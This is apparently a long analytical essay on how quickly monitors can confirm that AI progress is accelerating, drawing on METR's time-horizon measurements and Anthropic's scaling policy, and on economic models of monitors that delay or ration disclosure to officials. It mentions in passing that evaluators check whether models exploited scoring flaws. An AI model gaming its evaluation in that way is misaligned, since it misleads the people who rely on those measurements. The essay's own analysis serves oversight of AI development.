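These losses are slightly too high because they assume every detection takes the average time, and some come much sooner. The formula also overstates the delay for small shifts. It sets the threshold at ln 120, or about 4.8, which guarantees at least ten years between false alarms but in this example produces one only about every 60 years. A closer calculation shows that a threshold of 3 is enough for one false alarm in ten years, which reduces the average delay for the smaller shift to about 6.4 months. With that delay, the response would still lose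 about 41 percent of its value with the 12-month window and 88 percent with the three-month window.

Better measurement can save more time than a looser standard of proof. If the monitor halves the noise in its readings, a shift of one standard deviation becomes a shift of two, and the delay predicted by the formula falls by three quarters. Accepting ten times as many false alarms cuts the delay by only about half.

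In the 1960s, the mathematician Albert Shiryaev developed a Bayesian version of the problem. The observer starts with a probability for each possible date of change and updates her belief that the change has already happened. Suppose she gives it a probability of 0.2 and thinks the chance of a change in any month is 2 percent. Before the next reading, her belief rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.216. A reading of 1.5 is 2.7 times more likely after a shift of one standard deviation than before it, so it raises her belief to 0.43. She sounds the alarm once her belief passes a threshold. A threshold of 0.95 limits the chance that an alarm is false to 5 percent.

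A monitor that uses such a threshold may hold evidence long after it would have changed the responder's decision. If the responder's action threshold is 0.5, the odds must rise a further 19-fold before the monitor reports the evidence. With a shift of one standard deviation, that takes about ln 19 / 0.5 = 5.9 more months on average. A standard of proof that suits a scientific journal can be far too strict for a warning.

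### When an adverse event can end the wait

A fixed alarm threshold does not account for the risk that waiting will make the decision pointless. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2016) includes that risk in a model of medical and similar decisions. In one example, a doctor has to predict whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. Any deterioration happens at a random time, after which a prediction is worthless. The doctor's loss grows with each test and each unit of time she waits, and it also grows if she predicts wrongly or the patient deteriorates before she decides.

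The doctor's optimal policy is to keep testing while her belief stays within a certain range and to decide once it leaves. The range shrinks over time. It is also smaller if the latest test result is more worrying, because the event may then be close. Two doctors with the same belief can therefore be right to act differently if one has just seen a worse result.

After each test, the doctor can calculate the best date for the next one, which Alaa and van der Schaar call a rendezvous. Until then, she learns nothing unexpected unless the event occurs, so she has no reason to change the date. A longer gap can make the next test more informative, but it also gives the event more time to occur. In their numerical example, the first test is most informative after 42 units of time, but by then there is a 50 percent chance that the event has already happened. An earlier test may be better, depending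 on the costs.

When she stops testing, she compares the two possible errors. Let μ be her belief that the event is coming, C₀ the cost of a false warning and C₁ the cost of missing the event. Warning costs C₀(1 − μ) on average and staying silent costs C₁μ, so she should warn if

μ ≥ C₀ / (C₀ + C₁)

The published formula has C₁ in the numerator. This appears to be a slip, because it would make her slower to warn when missing the event is worse. If missing the event is nine times as bad as a false warning, she should warn once her probability for the event reaches 0.1.

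Her belief also falls while nothing happens. Suppose she starts at 0.5 and expects the event after 12 months on average, if it is coming at all. After six quiet months and no tests, her belief has fallen to 0.38. This reasoning applies to AI only if people would notice the event. A response window could close unnoticed, for example when a competitor copies a method in secret, and quiet months would then be no reason to lower the belief.

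The policy suggests that a monitor of AI acceleration should require less proof as the risk of waiting grows. After an alarming reading, the monitor should take the next measurement sooner, even if it is barely more confident that acceleration is real.

### What METR's measurements can confirm

METR's time horizon, a widely watched public measure of AI progress, is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR reported that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. METR (2026) repeated the estimates in January with 228 tasks instead of 170.

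| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The pace since 2024 is therefore more than twice the pace since 2019. An analyst who picks the start date after seeing the data could mistake an ordinary fast stretch for a change in the trend. CUSUM also searches every possible start date, but its threshold accounts for that search.

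METR's estimates also depend on its choice of tasks. On the new tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Changes like these made the trend since 2023 steeper, although the old and new trends are based on mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

By a rough calculation, this measure would take six or seven months to confirm that the pace had doubled, assuming a new model every month, independent errors, and a threshold that gives one false alarm in ten years. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If that is a 95 percent interval, it implies a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings. On the trend since 2019, the horizon grows by about 0.155 doublings a month, so if the pace doubled,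 the horizon would rise above the old trend by another 0.155 doublings each month. After six or seven months, it would be about twice as long as the old trend predicts.

A looser standard saves less time here than it did in the earlier table. The horizon moves further from the old trend each month, so later readings are much more informative than early ones. Accepting one false alarm a year shortens the wait by only about a month and a half.

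But the errors are not independent, because METR tests models on largely the same tasks and with the same statistical method. A mistake in the method can distort every estimate, and waiting for the next model won't reveal it. METR corrected such a mistake on 3 March 2026. Its method fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and an unnecessary penalty term had made the curves too flat. Removing the term lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less (METR, 2026).

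The correction changed the trend much less than it changed the latest horizons. If the horizon doubles every 89 days for 23 months, a 20 percent cut in the final value lengthens the doubling time to only about 92 days. A comparison between two recent models is far more sensitive to such a cut.

Other reasonable choices can change the estimate at least as much as correcting the mistake did. METR's corrected estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes, but it falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Better performance can even lower the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen to nine hours, because the fitted curve could then be steeper. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

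The scale could make steady progress look like acceleration. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that, for 26 AI systems, task difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. METR estimated a horizon of about five or six minutes for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour by February 2025. Part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may reflect progress through this easier range. That explanation works less well for later models, whose horizons lie beyond it.

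A monitor can also miss a real change because it has too little earlier data. The research organisation Epoch AI looked for a change in the trend on four measures and found acceleration on three. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering), so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

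In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evidence from publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Harder tasks can make the measure precise again for the strongest models, but METR would have to test older models on the same tasks to distinguish faster progress from the effect of changing the test.

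### Anthropic's test of sustained acceleration

Anthropic has built a confirmation period into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage dangerous capabilities. The policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research is a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of progress. A single fast quarter would not meet it, nor would a doubling caused by extra computing power.

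METR's investigation inside Anthropic put the company close to this threshold. On Anthropic's own index of test results, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The same calculation for the ends of the interval gives 1.4 and 2.4, so the data neither establish nor rule out a doubling due to AI.

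Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was less cautious, writing in a statement that thezvi quotes that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. According to Chan and Huamani, McCandlish promised on the day of METR's report that the company would publish its own assessment against the policy within weeks.

Requiring a speedup to be "sustained" can delay a warning considerably if progress is still accelerating. Suppose the pace rises steadily from 1.0 to 2.8 times its old level over a year and continues rising at the same rate. The pace passes 2 after about seven months, but its average over the previous 12 months does not reach 2 until almost 13 months, six months later. If the window for responding lasts 12 months on average, waiting for that average to reach 2 would lose about 39 percent of a response's value. METR estimated its trend differently, so this example doesn't model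 its result, but a long confirmation period delays a warning under any method.

The estimates for Anthropic rose as newer models entered the data. thezvi notes that, six weeks before METR's report, the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR reached 1.9 by adding models that Anthropic had not released. An outside monitor could have been waiting for public confirmation when the company already had the relevant measurements.

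Those internal readings can arrive quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, which is close to the monthly pace of data in the examples above. METR compared its evidence with the public risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

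METR's own estimate could still be too high. Apart from the doubt about messy tasks, METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. To settle these doubts, the monitor would need evidence from harder-to-grade work and a longer record of the earlier pace, since more months of the same index would settle neither.

### Publishing before confirmation

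The best argument for waiting is that frequent false alarms make every alarm less informative. Suppose acceleration will begin in five years on average. A monitor with one false alarm a year would raise about five false alarms before the real one, so a responder who knew only that an alarm had sounded should give it about a 17 percent chance of being real. With one false alarm in ten years, that chance would be about 67 percent. If she needs a probability of at least 50 percent to act, only the stricter monitor's alarm would justify a response.

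False alarms also waste money and attention. METR found examples when it tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a project in which volunteers compete to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checks showed that their gains were random noise. The later models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. A monitor that announced each result before checking it would have been wrong about two of the four.

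The public reaction to Opus 4.6 shows what can happen when a noisy result comes out quickly. METR published its first estimate on 20 February 2026, 11 days before it corrected its method. On 25 February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the response to the latest results as panicked. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, later pointed out that the model's interval ran from five to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could have been "a statistical artifact."

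These examples support checking a finding before calling it established, but the monitor could have published it as provisional. Even a 20 percent correction was small compared with the interval for Opus 4.6. The false-alarm argument also assumes the monitor can only announce or stay silent. If it publishes its current belief and the data behind it, each responder can apply her own threshold and start preparing before she is ready to act.

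METR's 2025 paper contains such a provisional finding. Ziegler and colleagues could have left out the possible acceleration in 2024 until METR had a larger set of tasks. METR published revised estimates based on that larger set ten months later, and they also suggested an acceleration. If the window averages 12 months, a ten-month hold would lose about 57 percent of a response's value. The later estimates did not prove that the acceleration was real, so a monitor that insisted on proof would have waited even longer.

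Readers may miss the uncertainty even when it is stated. In a January post for METR (2026), a main author on METR's original paper complained that many people overstated the precision of its measurements. Lee found that readers had to hover over the Opus 4.6 data point to see its interval. David Rein of METR wrote that when the organisation called the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it." A monitor that publishes early should therefore put the range in its headline and say which result would make it withdraw the finding.

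A short hold for a specific check is easier to defend than an open-ended wait for certainty. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff look for cases in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. A two-week delay reduces a response's value by about 4 percent with a 12-month average window and 15 percent with a three-month window. Waiting six months for a clearer trend would reduce it by 39 and 86 percent, respectively.

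If the monitor waits for more evidence, a different kind of measurement may be more informative than another reading of the same index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data on OpenAI's internal work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. This challenges a claim of acceleration across all research more directly than another coding score could, but it does not rule out faster progress on well-specified tasks, which METR reported at Anthropic.

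## Holding a finding to make a decision-maker wait

A monitor may also delay because it disagrees with the responder about when to act. A laboratory that would lose revenue from a government intervention could want the government to wait, even if both accept that intervening will eventually be right. Unlike the sender in Urgun and Whitmeyer's model, who loses from delay, this monitor benefits from it. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, work out what such a monitor would disclose and when. Their examples are drug companies, product managers and equipment makers, so applying their results to AI monitoring is an inference.

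### When the responder would act on her own

The responder can take one irreversible action at a time of her choice, and the action is worth

θX − I

X is a public quantity that changes randomly, θ is a fixed quantity that nobody knows at first, and I is the cost of acting. In AI monitoring, the action might be a permanent limit on how companies use AI in research. X could stand for the capability of publicly known systems, and θ could be high if AI is driving its own progress and zero if it is not. The monitor controls the evidence about θ. It values the action as the responder does, except that its cost is different, so it prefers to act later than the responder if its cost is higher and earlier if its cost is lower.

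Suppose first that the monitor provides no evidence. Write m for the average value of θ given the responder's belief, and suppose she plans to act when X first reaches some level b. If X is now at x, her plan is worth

(x/b)^β × (mb − I)

The factor (x/b)^β is the average discount for the time that X takes to reach b. The exponent β is the solution above 1 of

½φ²β(β − 1) + μβ = r

where μ is the average growth rate of X, φ is its volatility and r is the discount rate. A higher b means a larger payoff but a longer wait. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best threshold:

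b = β/(β − 1) × I/m

Suppose r is 0.1 a year, μ is zero, φ is 0.2, and θ is either 2 or 0. The cost is 1 for the responder and 1.2 for the monitor. The equation for β becomes β² − β − 5 = 0, so β is about 2.79 and the threshold is 1.56 × I/m. A responder who knew that θ was 2 would break even at X = 0.5 but would wait until X reached about 0.78, because waiting protects her if X falls. The monitor would want her to act at about 0.93. If θ is 0, neither would ever want action.

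### A two-period example

Orlov and colleagues first explain their results with a responder who has only two chances to act. In an illustrative case, X is 1 this year and is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5 next year. A payoff next year counts for 90 percent of the same payoff today. The responder assigns a probability of 0.9 to θ being 2.

Acting today is worth 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 to her. If she expects no further evidence, waiting is worth 0.9 × ½ × (0.9 × 2 × 1.5 − 1) ≈ 0.77, so she acts today.

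Suppose there is also a monitor that opposes action whatever θ is. If X rises to 1.5 next year, the responder will act if her belief that θ is 2 exceeds 1/3. The monitor's best test then either reveals that θ is 2 or lowers her belief to exactly 1/3, where she is indifferent and does not act. This test makes action less likely but leaves her expected payoff unchanged. She foresees this, so next year's test gives her no reason to wait.

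The monitor must therefore persuade her this year. She acts today if her belief that θ = 2 is above about 0.85, so the monitor runs a test that reveals θ = 2 with probability 0.35 and otherwise lowers her belief to 0.85. She waits 65 percent of the time, and her expected payoff is still 0.8.

A binding promise to disclose everything next year would work better for the monitor. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 0.9 × ½ × (2 × 1.5 − 1) = 0.81, and the responder would certainly wait. The chance that she ever acts would be 45 percent, compared with 60 percent if the monitor runs its preferred tests in both years. But once she has waited, the monitor would prefer to break the promise and run the less informative test.

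A monitor with a cost of 1.2 does not need to bind itself. It will disclose everything next year anyway, because it wants the responder to act if θ is 2 and X reaches 1.5. She knows this and waits. The monitor says nothing this year because, if θ is 2, action today is worth 0.80 to it and waiting is worth 0.81. The responder also gets 0.81, which is slightly more than she would get without any evidence but less than the 0.90 she would get if the monitor told her everything today.

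### Promising to disclose everything later

The full model has no final date, but a promise to disclose later works in much the same way. Orlov and colleagues prove that if a monitor wants the responder to act later and can commit to a disclosure policy in advance, it should stay silent until X reaches a set level and then disclose everything. The prospect of learning θ gives the responder a reason to wait.

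If the monitor cannot bind itself, the promise is credible only when the responder is willing to wait until the monitor itself wants her to know. In the worked case, that is when X reaches 0.93. Let y\* be the highest belief at which she will wait that long, and let x\* be the level of X at which she would otherwise act with that belief. At that point she is indifferent:

I/(β − 1) = y\* × (x\*/0.93)^β × (2 × 0.93 − I)

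The left side is her payoff from acting at x\*, and the right side is her expected payoff from waiting for the disclosure. Since x\* = 0.78/y\*, the solution is x\* ≈ 0.81 and y\* ≈ 0.96. The monitor can therefore make her wait unless she is already more than 96 percent sure that θ is 2.

Promises become much less credible as the two sides' aims diverge. The last column of the table compares the responder's payoff with her payoff under immediate disclosure, assuming she is willing to wait and X starts at or below 0.78.

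| Monitor's cost | Level of X at which it discloses everything | Highest belief at which she waits | Share of her payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.71 | 45% |
| 3 | 2.34 | 0.52 | 69% |

She still does better in each of these cases than she would with no evidence. If her belief is 0.5, for example, without evidence she would not act until X reached 1.56. A disclosure at 0.93 lets her act sooner if θ is 2 and prevents a mistake if θ is 0.

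The responder may also never receive the disclosure. X has no upward trend in this example, so with probability 1/6 it never rises from 0.78 to 0.93 and the monitor never discloses, even though the responder would have acted at 0.78 had she known that θ was 2. In an earlier version of the paper, *Persuading the Regulator to Wait*, the responder is a regulator who sometimes regrets waiting too long.

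The monitor in the basic model delays the test rather than withholding its result, which becomes public at once. A company could do the same by putting off a study of how much AI speeds up its research. Orlov and colleagues argue that the same outcomes are possible if the monitor already knows θ, provided that the responder infers nothing from its choice of tests. That is a strong assumption about a government dealing with a company that could easily have measured its own progress.

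### Pipetting

If the responder's belief is too high for her to wait for full disclosure, the monitor "pipets" information, releasing just enough to keep her from acting.

Suppose a monitor has a cost of 2 and a responder has a belief of 0.9. She would act on her own when X reached 0.87. At that level the monitor would count action as a loss even if θ were 2, because 2 × 0.87 is less than its cost. It therefore starts running tests that might reveal θ = 2. Each time a test doesn't reveal this, her belief falls just enough for her to keep waiting.

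As X rises from 0.87 to 1.09, her belief falls from 0.9 to 0.71 unless a test reveals that θ is 2. Since her average belief must stay at 0.9, the total chance of that revelation is

(0.9 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.65

In the other 35 percent of cases, she becomes willing to wait for full disclosure at X = 1.56. A monitor that could commit in advance would skip these tests and promise to reveal everything when X reached 1.09, and she would wait.

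Pipetting gives the responder a series of genuine test results, but her expected payoff is the same as if the monitor did not exist. This is because acting at once remains one of her best choices whatever a test shows, and she would have acted at once without it.

Orlov and colleagues suggest treating a long run of inconclusive tests as a possible sign of pipetting. A laboratory that pipets information might publish one small study after another, each finding no firm evidence that AI is accelerating its research. But an honest monitor with noisy data would also get inconclusive results. A government could instead check whether the laboratory had a more informative test available and chose not to run it.

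In the drug industry, for comparison, a company usually tolerates more risk from its drug than the regulator does. If the regulator has only mild concerns, the model predicts that the company will run a decisive test late and recall the drug voluntarily if the result is bad. If the concerns are serious, the company will run noisy tests, and any recall will be against its wishes. Orlov and colleagues cite only anecdotal evidence for this pattern.

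They also argue that drug companies have a reason to delegate trials to outside research organisations, because delegating commits the companies to future tests. The model predicts that outsourced trials will be more informative on average but will come later. An AI company that contracts with an outside evaluator could gain in the same way, since the contract makes its promise of later evidence believable. Officials should therefore ask who chose the evaluation date as well as whether the evaluator is independent.

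### A monitor that wants earlier action

An independent evaluator may worry more about AI than the government does and want the government to act sooner. In the model, such a monitor has a lower cost than the responder. It might want to send one alarming but imprecise message and then say nothing more, as the monitor with the false alarms did. In a special case of the model, this is the monitor's best plan if it can commit to it in advance.

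Without a binding commitment, the plan fails because the responder knows that if she hesitates, the monitor will be tempted to add more evidence to persuade her. She therefore hesitates, and the monitor does best to disclose everything immediately. Orlov and colleagues prove that this outcome is always an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. It is essentially the only equilibrium if X starts at or below the level at which she would act if she knew that θ was high.

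Being able to provide evidence can even leave this monitor worse off. Suppose θ is 2 or 1 with equal probability, X is 1.2, and the costs are 1 for the responder and 0.4 for the monitor. The other numbers are unchanged.

- With no evidence available, she acts at once, because X is above her threshold of 1.04. Her payoff is 0.80 and the monitor's is 1.40.
- With immediate disclosure, she acts at once if θ is 2 but waits until X reaches 1.56 if θ is 1. Her expected payoff rises to 0.83, and the monitor's falls to 1.28.

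The monitor would gain if it could promise never to disclose anything. Since it can't, an evaluator known to favour early action has little to gain from holding a finding. Disagreement about timing therefore doesn't always weaken the case for immediate release.

The type of organisation doesn't determine whether it prefers earlier or later action. A laboratory might want early regulation if it expected the rules to hurt its competitors more. An evaluator might want later action if it relied on the company for access or feared the embarrassment of a false alarm. Officials would have to judge each monitor's aims before using either result.

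### Claims that nobody can check

A monitor may have to ask the responder to believe it without proof. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies a similar decision in which the informed side knows θ but can only recommend acting or waiting.

A recommendation to act can be credible even when it comes from someone who prefers late action. Suppose a laboratory waits until the moment it prefers, then tells the government to act. The government realises that it should have acted earlier, but since it can't go back, its best choice is to act at once. Because the government will follow the advice, the laboratory has no reason to lie, so it tells the truth late.

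This works only if the disagreement is moderate. In one of Grenadier and colleagues' numerical examples, θ is equally likely to take any value between 0.15 and 1, and the cost of acting is 1 for the responder and 1.25 for the adviser. The responder follows the advice if θ is above 0.25. If θ is lower, she eventually stops waiting and acts without a recommendation. If the adviser's cost were about 74 percent or more above hers, she would ignore its advice.

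An evaluator that prefers early action has more trouble being believed. If it recommended action at its own preferred time, the government would infer θ and wait a little longer, which would give the evaluator a reason to exaggerate. At best, the government learns roughly how large θ is, and repeated messages convey no more than a single message.

This disadvantage reverses when others can check the evidence, because an evaluator that wants early action then ends up disclosing everything. Such an evaluator therefore has a strong reason to publish verifiable data. Redactions like those in METR's report on Anthropic can weaken a warning because readers have to take more of it on trust.

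A responder can also delegate the decision to the adviser. Grenadier and colleagues find that delegating helps the responder if the adviser is only slightly biased towards early action, but adds nothing if the adviser is biased towards late action. A government might therefore let a trusted evaluator trigger a limited response, such as an inspection, but it would gain nothing by giving a reluctant laboratory the same power.

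### Promised information as a reward for work

Delayed disclosure can also keep someone working. *Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) studies a worker who does not know how long a task will take and a principal who does. The principal does best by first making the worker optimistic that the task is easy. If it is hard, the principal tells him only after he has done enough to make finishing worthwhile, so he completes a task he would not have started had he known.

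Suppose a government office is considering building an inspection system worth five months of its staff's work. The system takes two months to build if the task is easy and six if it is hard, and the office thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it is easy. If the monitor reveals at the start that the task is hard, the office will not build the system. If the monitor waits two months to reveal this, the office will finish, because only four months of work remain on a system worth five. It will have spent six months in total, one more than the system is worth.

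The office would agree to start even if it knew about the delay, because its expected gain would still be 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 months. With immediate disclosure, it would expect to gain 2.4 months. The monitor therefore gets more hard systems built by delaying, but the office's expected gain falls by 0.2 months.

Hiding information can also hurt the side that hides it. *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard* examines a principal who designs pay and feedback together. The best plan starts with a phase of no feedback and ends with full transparency. Withholding feedback produces more effort, but an uninformed worker is more expensive to motivate. Officials could similarly be less willing to prepare if a monitor keeps them uninformed.

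### Action neither too early nor too late

Many monitors would probably say that they want officials to act at the right time, and would see acting too early and acting too late as separate failures. Chen and Liu (2026) analyse a sender with this kind of preference in *Accelerator and Brake*. The responder works on a risky project and can abandon it for good at any time. The project may not be feasible. If it is feasible, a breakthrough comes at a random time, so the responder becomes more pessimistic the longer she works without one. The sender knows whether a breakthrough would be worth a lot or a little to the responder.

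Suppose that breakthroughs in a feasible project take a year on average, the chance of feasibility is 50 percent and the discount rate is 10 percent. A breakthrough is worth either 1.3 or 2 times as much to the responder as her safe alternative. She would quit after about eight months if she knew the value was low and after about 26 months if she knew it was high. A sender who values a breakthrough at 1.5 times the alternative wants her to quit after about 17 months.

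Chen and Liu prove that the sender needs at most two disclosures:

- **The accelerator** comes before the sender's preferred date. With some probability, the sender reveals that the value is low, and the responder quits. If she hears nothing, she becomes more optimistic and continues.
- **The brake** comes after that date. With some probability, the sender reveals that the value is high, and she continues. If she hears nothing, she becomes more pessimistic and quits.

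The sender doesn't need an accelerator if the responder would work past the sender's preferred date anyway. If the responder is very pessimistic, the sender's best plan is to tell her everything on a single early date, so there is no need for a brake.

In the case of AI, the project is unrestricted development and quitting is intervention. The accelerator would encourage a nervous government to keep waiting, and the brake would prompt a complacent one to act. This assumes that the monitor knows the right date for intervention, which is much of what governments and laboratories disagree about.

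The two-disclosure plan also depends on how patient the sender and responder are and whether the sender can commit to a plan. If the responder is much more impatient than the sender, the best plan may release bad news gradually for a time. A sender that can't commit also releases bad news gradually if the responder would otherwise quit too soon.

In the example, suppose the responder thinks there is only a 15 percent chance that the value is high. The sender says nothing for about 13 months, then gradually reveals low values. By month 17, it has revealed about 56 percent of the low-value projects, and the responder then abandons all the rest. As with pipetting, a lack of commitment makes the sender replace a planned disclosure with a gradual one. Koh and colleagues found no loss from a lack of commitment in their model, but Chen and Liu point out that the proof of that result requires information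 to be the responder's only reason to continue.

### If the response window can close

Orlov and colleagues gave their model an infinite horizon so that an approaching deadline would not affect behaviour. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that the time to respond will run out, which could make waiting look much less harmful than it is for a government facing accelerating AI.

A constant risk of closure is easy to add, however. Grenadier and colleagues note that the discount rate can include the chance per unit of time that the opportunity disappears. A window that lasts 12 months on average adds 1 to the annual rate, and a three-month window adds 4. With costs of 1 and 1.2 and no trend in X, the results become:

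| Average window | She would act, knowing θ = 2 | Monitor discloses | Highest belief at which she waits | Share of her payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never closes | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 6% |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 39% |
| 3 months | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 73% |

The monitor can still persuade the decision-maker to wait under most of the beliefs she might hold, because any evidence is better than none. But the same disagreement about cost now does far more harm. A laboratory could truthfully say that the government chose to wait for its report, even though the wait destroyed most of the value of acting.

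These losses depend heavily on how fast X moves. If X grew at an average rate of 50 percent a year, the loss with a 12-month window would be only about 3 percent, because X would reach the monitor's level sooner and acting would become more valuable in the meantime. But X stands for AI capability, and greater capability may itself close the window, so a monitor that waits for X to reach a certain level could be waiting for the same growth that closes the window. The constant-risk calculation leaves out this connection.

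A fixed deadline would not remove the incentive to pipet. In the two-period example, the responder has a last chance to act, yet the monitor that opposes all action still pipets. A laboratory in that position would want the deadline to pass without action, so officials should give no weight to its promise to disclose later.

### Whether strategic withholding is legitimate

Even if the timing works, withholding evidence to steer officials needs a justification that the model does not supply. The model takes the monitor's cost as an input, which could reflect a sincere concern about premature regulation or lost revenue. Officials answer to legislatures, courts and voters for their decisions. A monitor that times its evidence to change those decisions takes some of the officials' power without the same accountability.

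The best defence of withholding a finding for a time is that the responder consents to it. She knows how the monitor will behave, receives no false information and can act whenever she likes. When her aims are close to the monitor's, she also does better than she would with no evidence. And a company that had to publish every result immediately might avoid measuring its progress.

This defence has some force if the monitor owes the responder nothing. It is much weaker if the responder is entitled to the evidence, for example because a law requires disclosure or because public money paid for the measurement. The fair comparison is then with immediate release, and the delay leaves her worse off than that even when the disagreement is small. The defence also fails for pipetting, which gives her no expected benefit. It doesn't fit a real government that doesn't know the monitor's aims either,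 because the responder in the model knows them exactly.

A monitor might think it judges the costs of intervening better than the government does, perhaps because it believes a failed early intervention would discredit later ones. It could publish the evidence together with that argument, since real officials can change their minds about the costs, unlike the responder in the model, whose cost is fixed. Withholding helps the monitor only if it expects to lose the argument, which is when officials most need the evidence.

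The risk of panic doesn't support the argument for delay either, at least not within this model, because the model's responder never panics. A monitor that fears an overreaction has the same goal as officials, so it can discuss safeguards with them in advance and doesn't need to exploit a disagreement about when to act.

A hold is easier to justify if the responder agreed to the release rule beforehand and knew the monitor's interests. For example, a government could accept a two-week hold for checking data but refuse to let a company choose a release date that protects its revenue. Requiring a company to disclose its results is not enough, because it can still postpone the test. Orlov and colleagues describe their work as a step towards understanding how people can manipulate information even under strict disclosure requirements. To prevent such manipulation, officials would also have to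 set the dates and scope of the tests.

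## What silence tells the audience while a warning is held back

A monitor that delays its warnings changes what people can infer when no warning comes. If a responder expects an alarm as soon as AI acceleration begins, a month without one reassures her, but it reassures her much less if she suspects that the monitor would withhold such a finding. The economic models of this problem concern office workers, companies and election campaigns, so applying them to AI monitoring is an inference.

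### An alarm that sounds late on purpose

In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) studies a sender who watches a random process and decides what to tell someone who cannot see it. In the main example, a worker stops to check his email once he thinks it likely enough that a message has arrived. His employer knows when messages arrive, wants him to keep working, and chooses in advance a rule for when the computer will beep.

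Here a government replaces the worker and a laboratory replaces the employer. The event is the start of self-accelerating progress, which comes at a random time with a constant rate of λ per month. The laboratory sees it immediately. The government leaves AI development unrestricted until its belief that the event has happened exceeds a threshold p\*, and the laboratory wants development to stay unrestricted for as long as possible.

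If the laboratory never sounds an alarm, the government's belief after t months is 1 − exp(−λt). It reaches the threshold after

t\* = −ln(1 − p\*)/λ

The government's belief that the event has happened reaches a threshold of 0.3 after about 4.3 months if it expects the event in 12 months on average, and after about 1.1 months if it expects the event in three.

An immediate alarm serves the laboratory better than permanent silence. While the government hears nothing, it knows the event has not happened, so its belief stays at 0 and development continues for 12 months on average. But this reassures the government more than the laboratory needs, because the government would tolerate any belief up to 0.3.

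The laboratory can use that slack by sounding the alarm exactly t\* months after the event. A government that has heard nothing then knows only that the event had not happened by t\* months ago. The chance that it has happened since is 1 − exp(−λt\*), which equals p\*. The government's belief that the event has happened rises to 0.3 during the first 4.3 months and stays there until the alarm sounds, so the government never quite has reason to act before then. Development continues for 16.3 months on average.

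No other rule could keep development going longer. After 12 months, the probability that the event has happened is 0.63. The government's possible beliefs must average 0.63, and it leaves development alone only if its belief is 0.3 or less. The chance that it does so is highest when its belief is always either 0.3 or 1, and is then 0.37/0.7, or 53 percent. The delayed alarm achieves the maximum for every date after t\*, while an immediate alarm achieves only 37 percent at 12 months. In the paper's online appendix, Ely proves the result for a sender who discounts the future.

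The government gains nothing from the delayed alarm. Suppose unrestricted development gives it a payoff of 3 a month before the event and −7 a month afterwards, so that it is indifferent when it puts the probability that the event has happened at 0.3. Without discounting, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Average time until the government acts, event expected in 12 months | Same, event expected in 3 months | Value to the government, event expected in 12 months |
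|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 4.3 months | 1.1 months | 6 |
| Immediate alarm | 12 months | 3 months | 36 |
| Delayed alarm | 16.3 months | 4.1 months | 6 |

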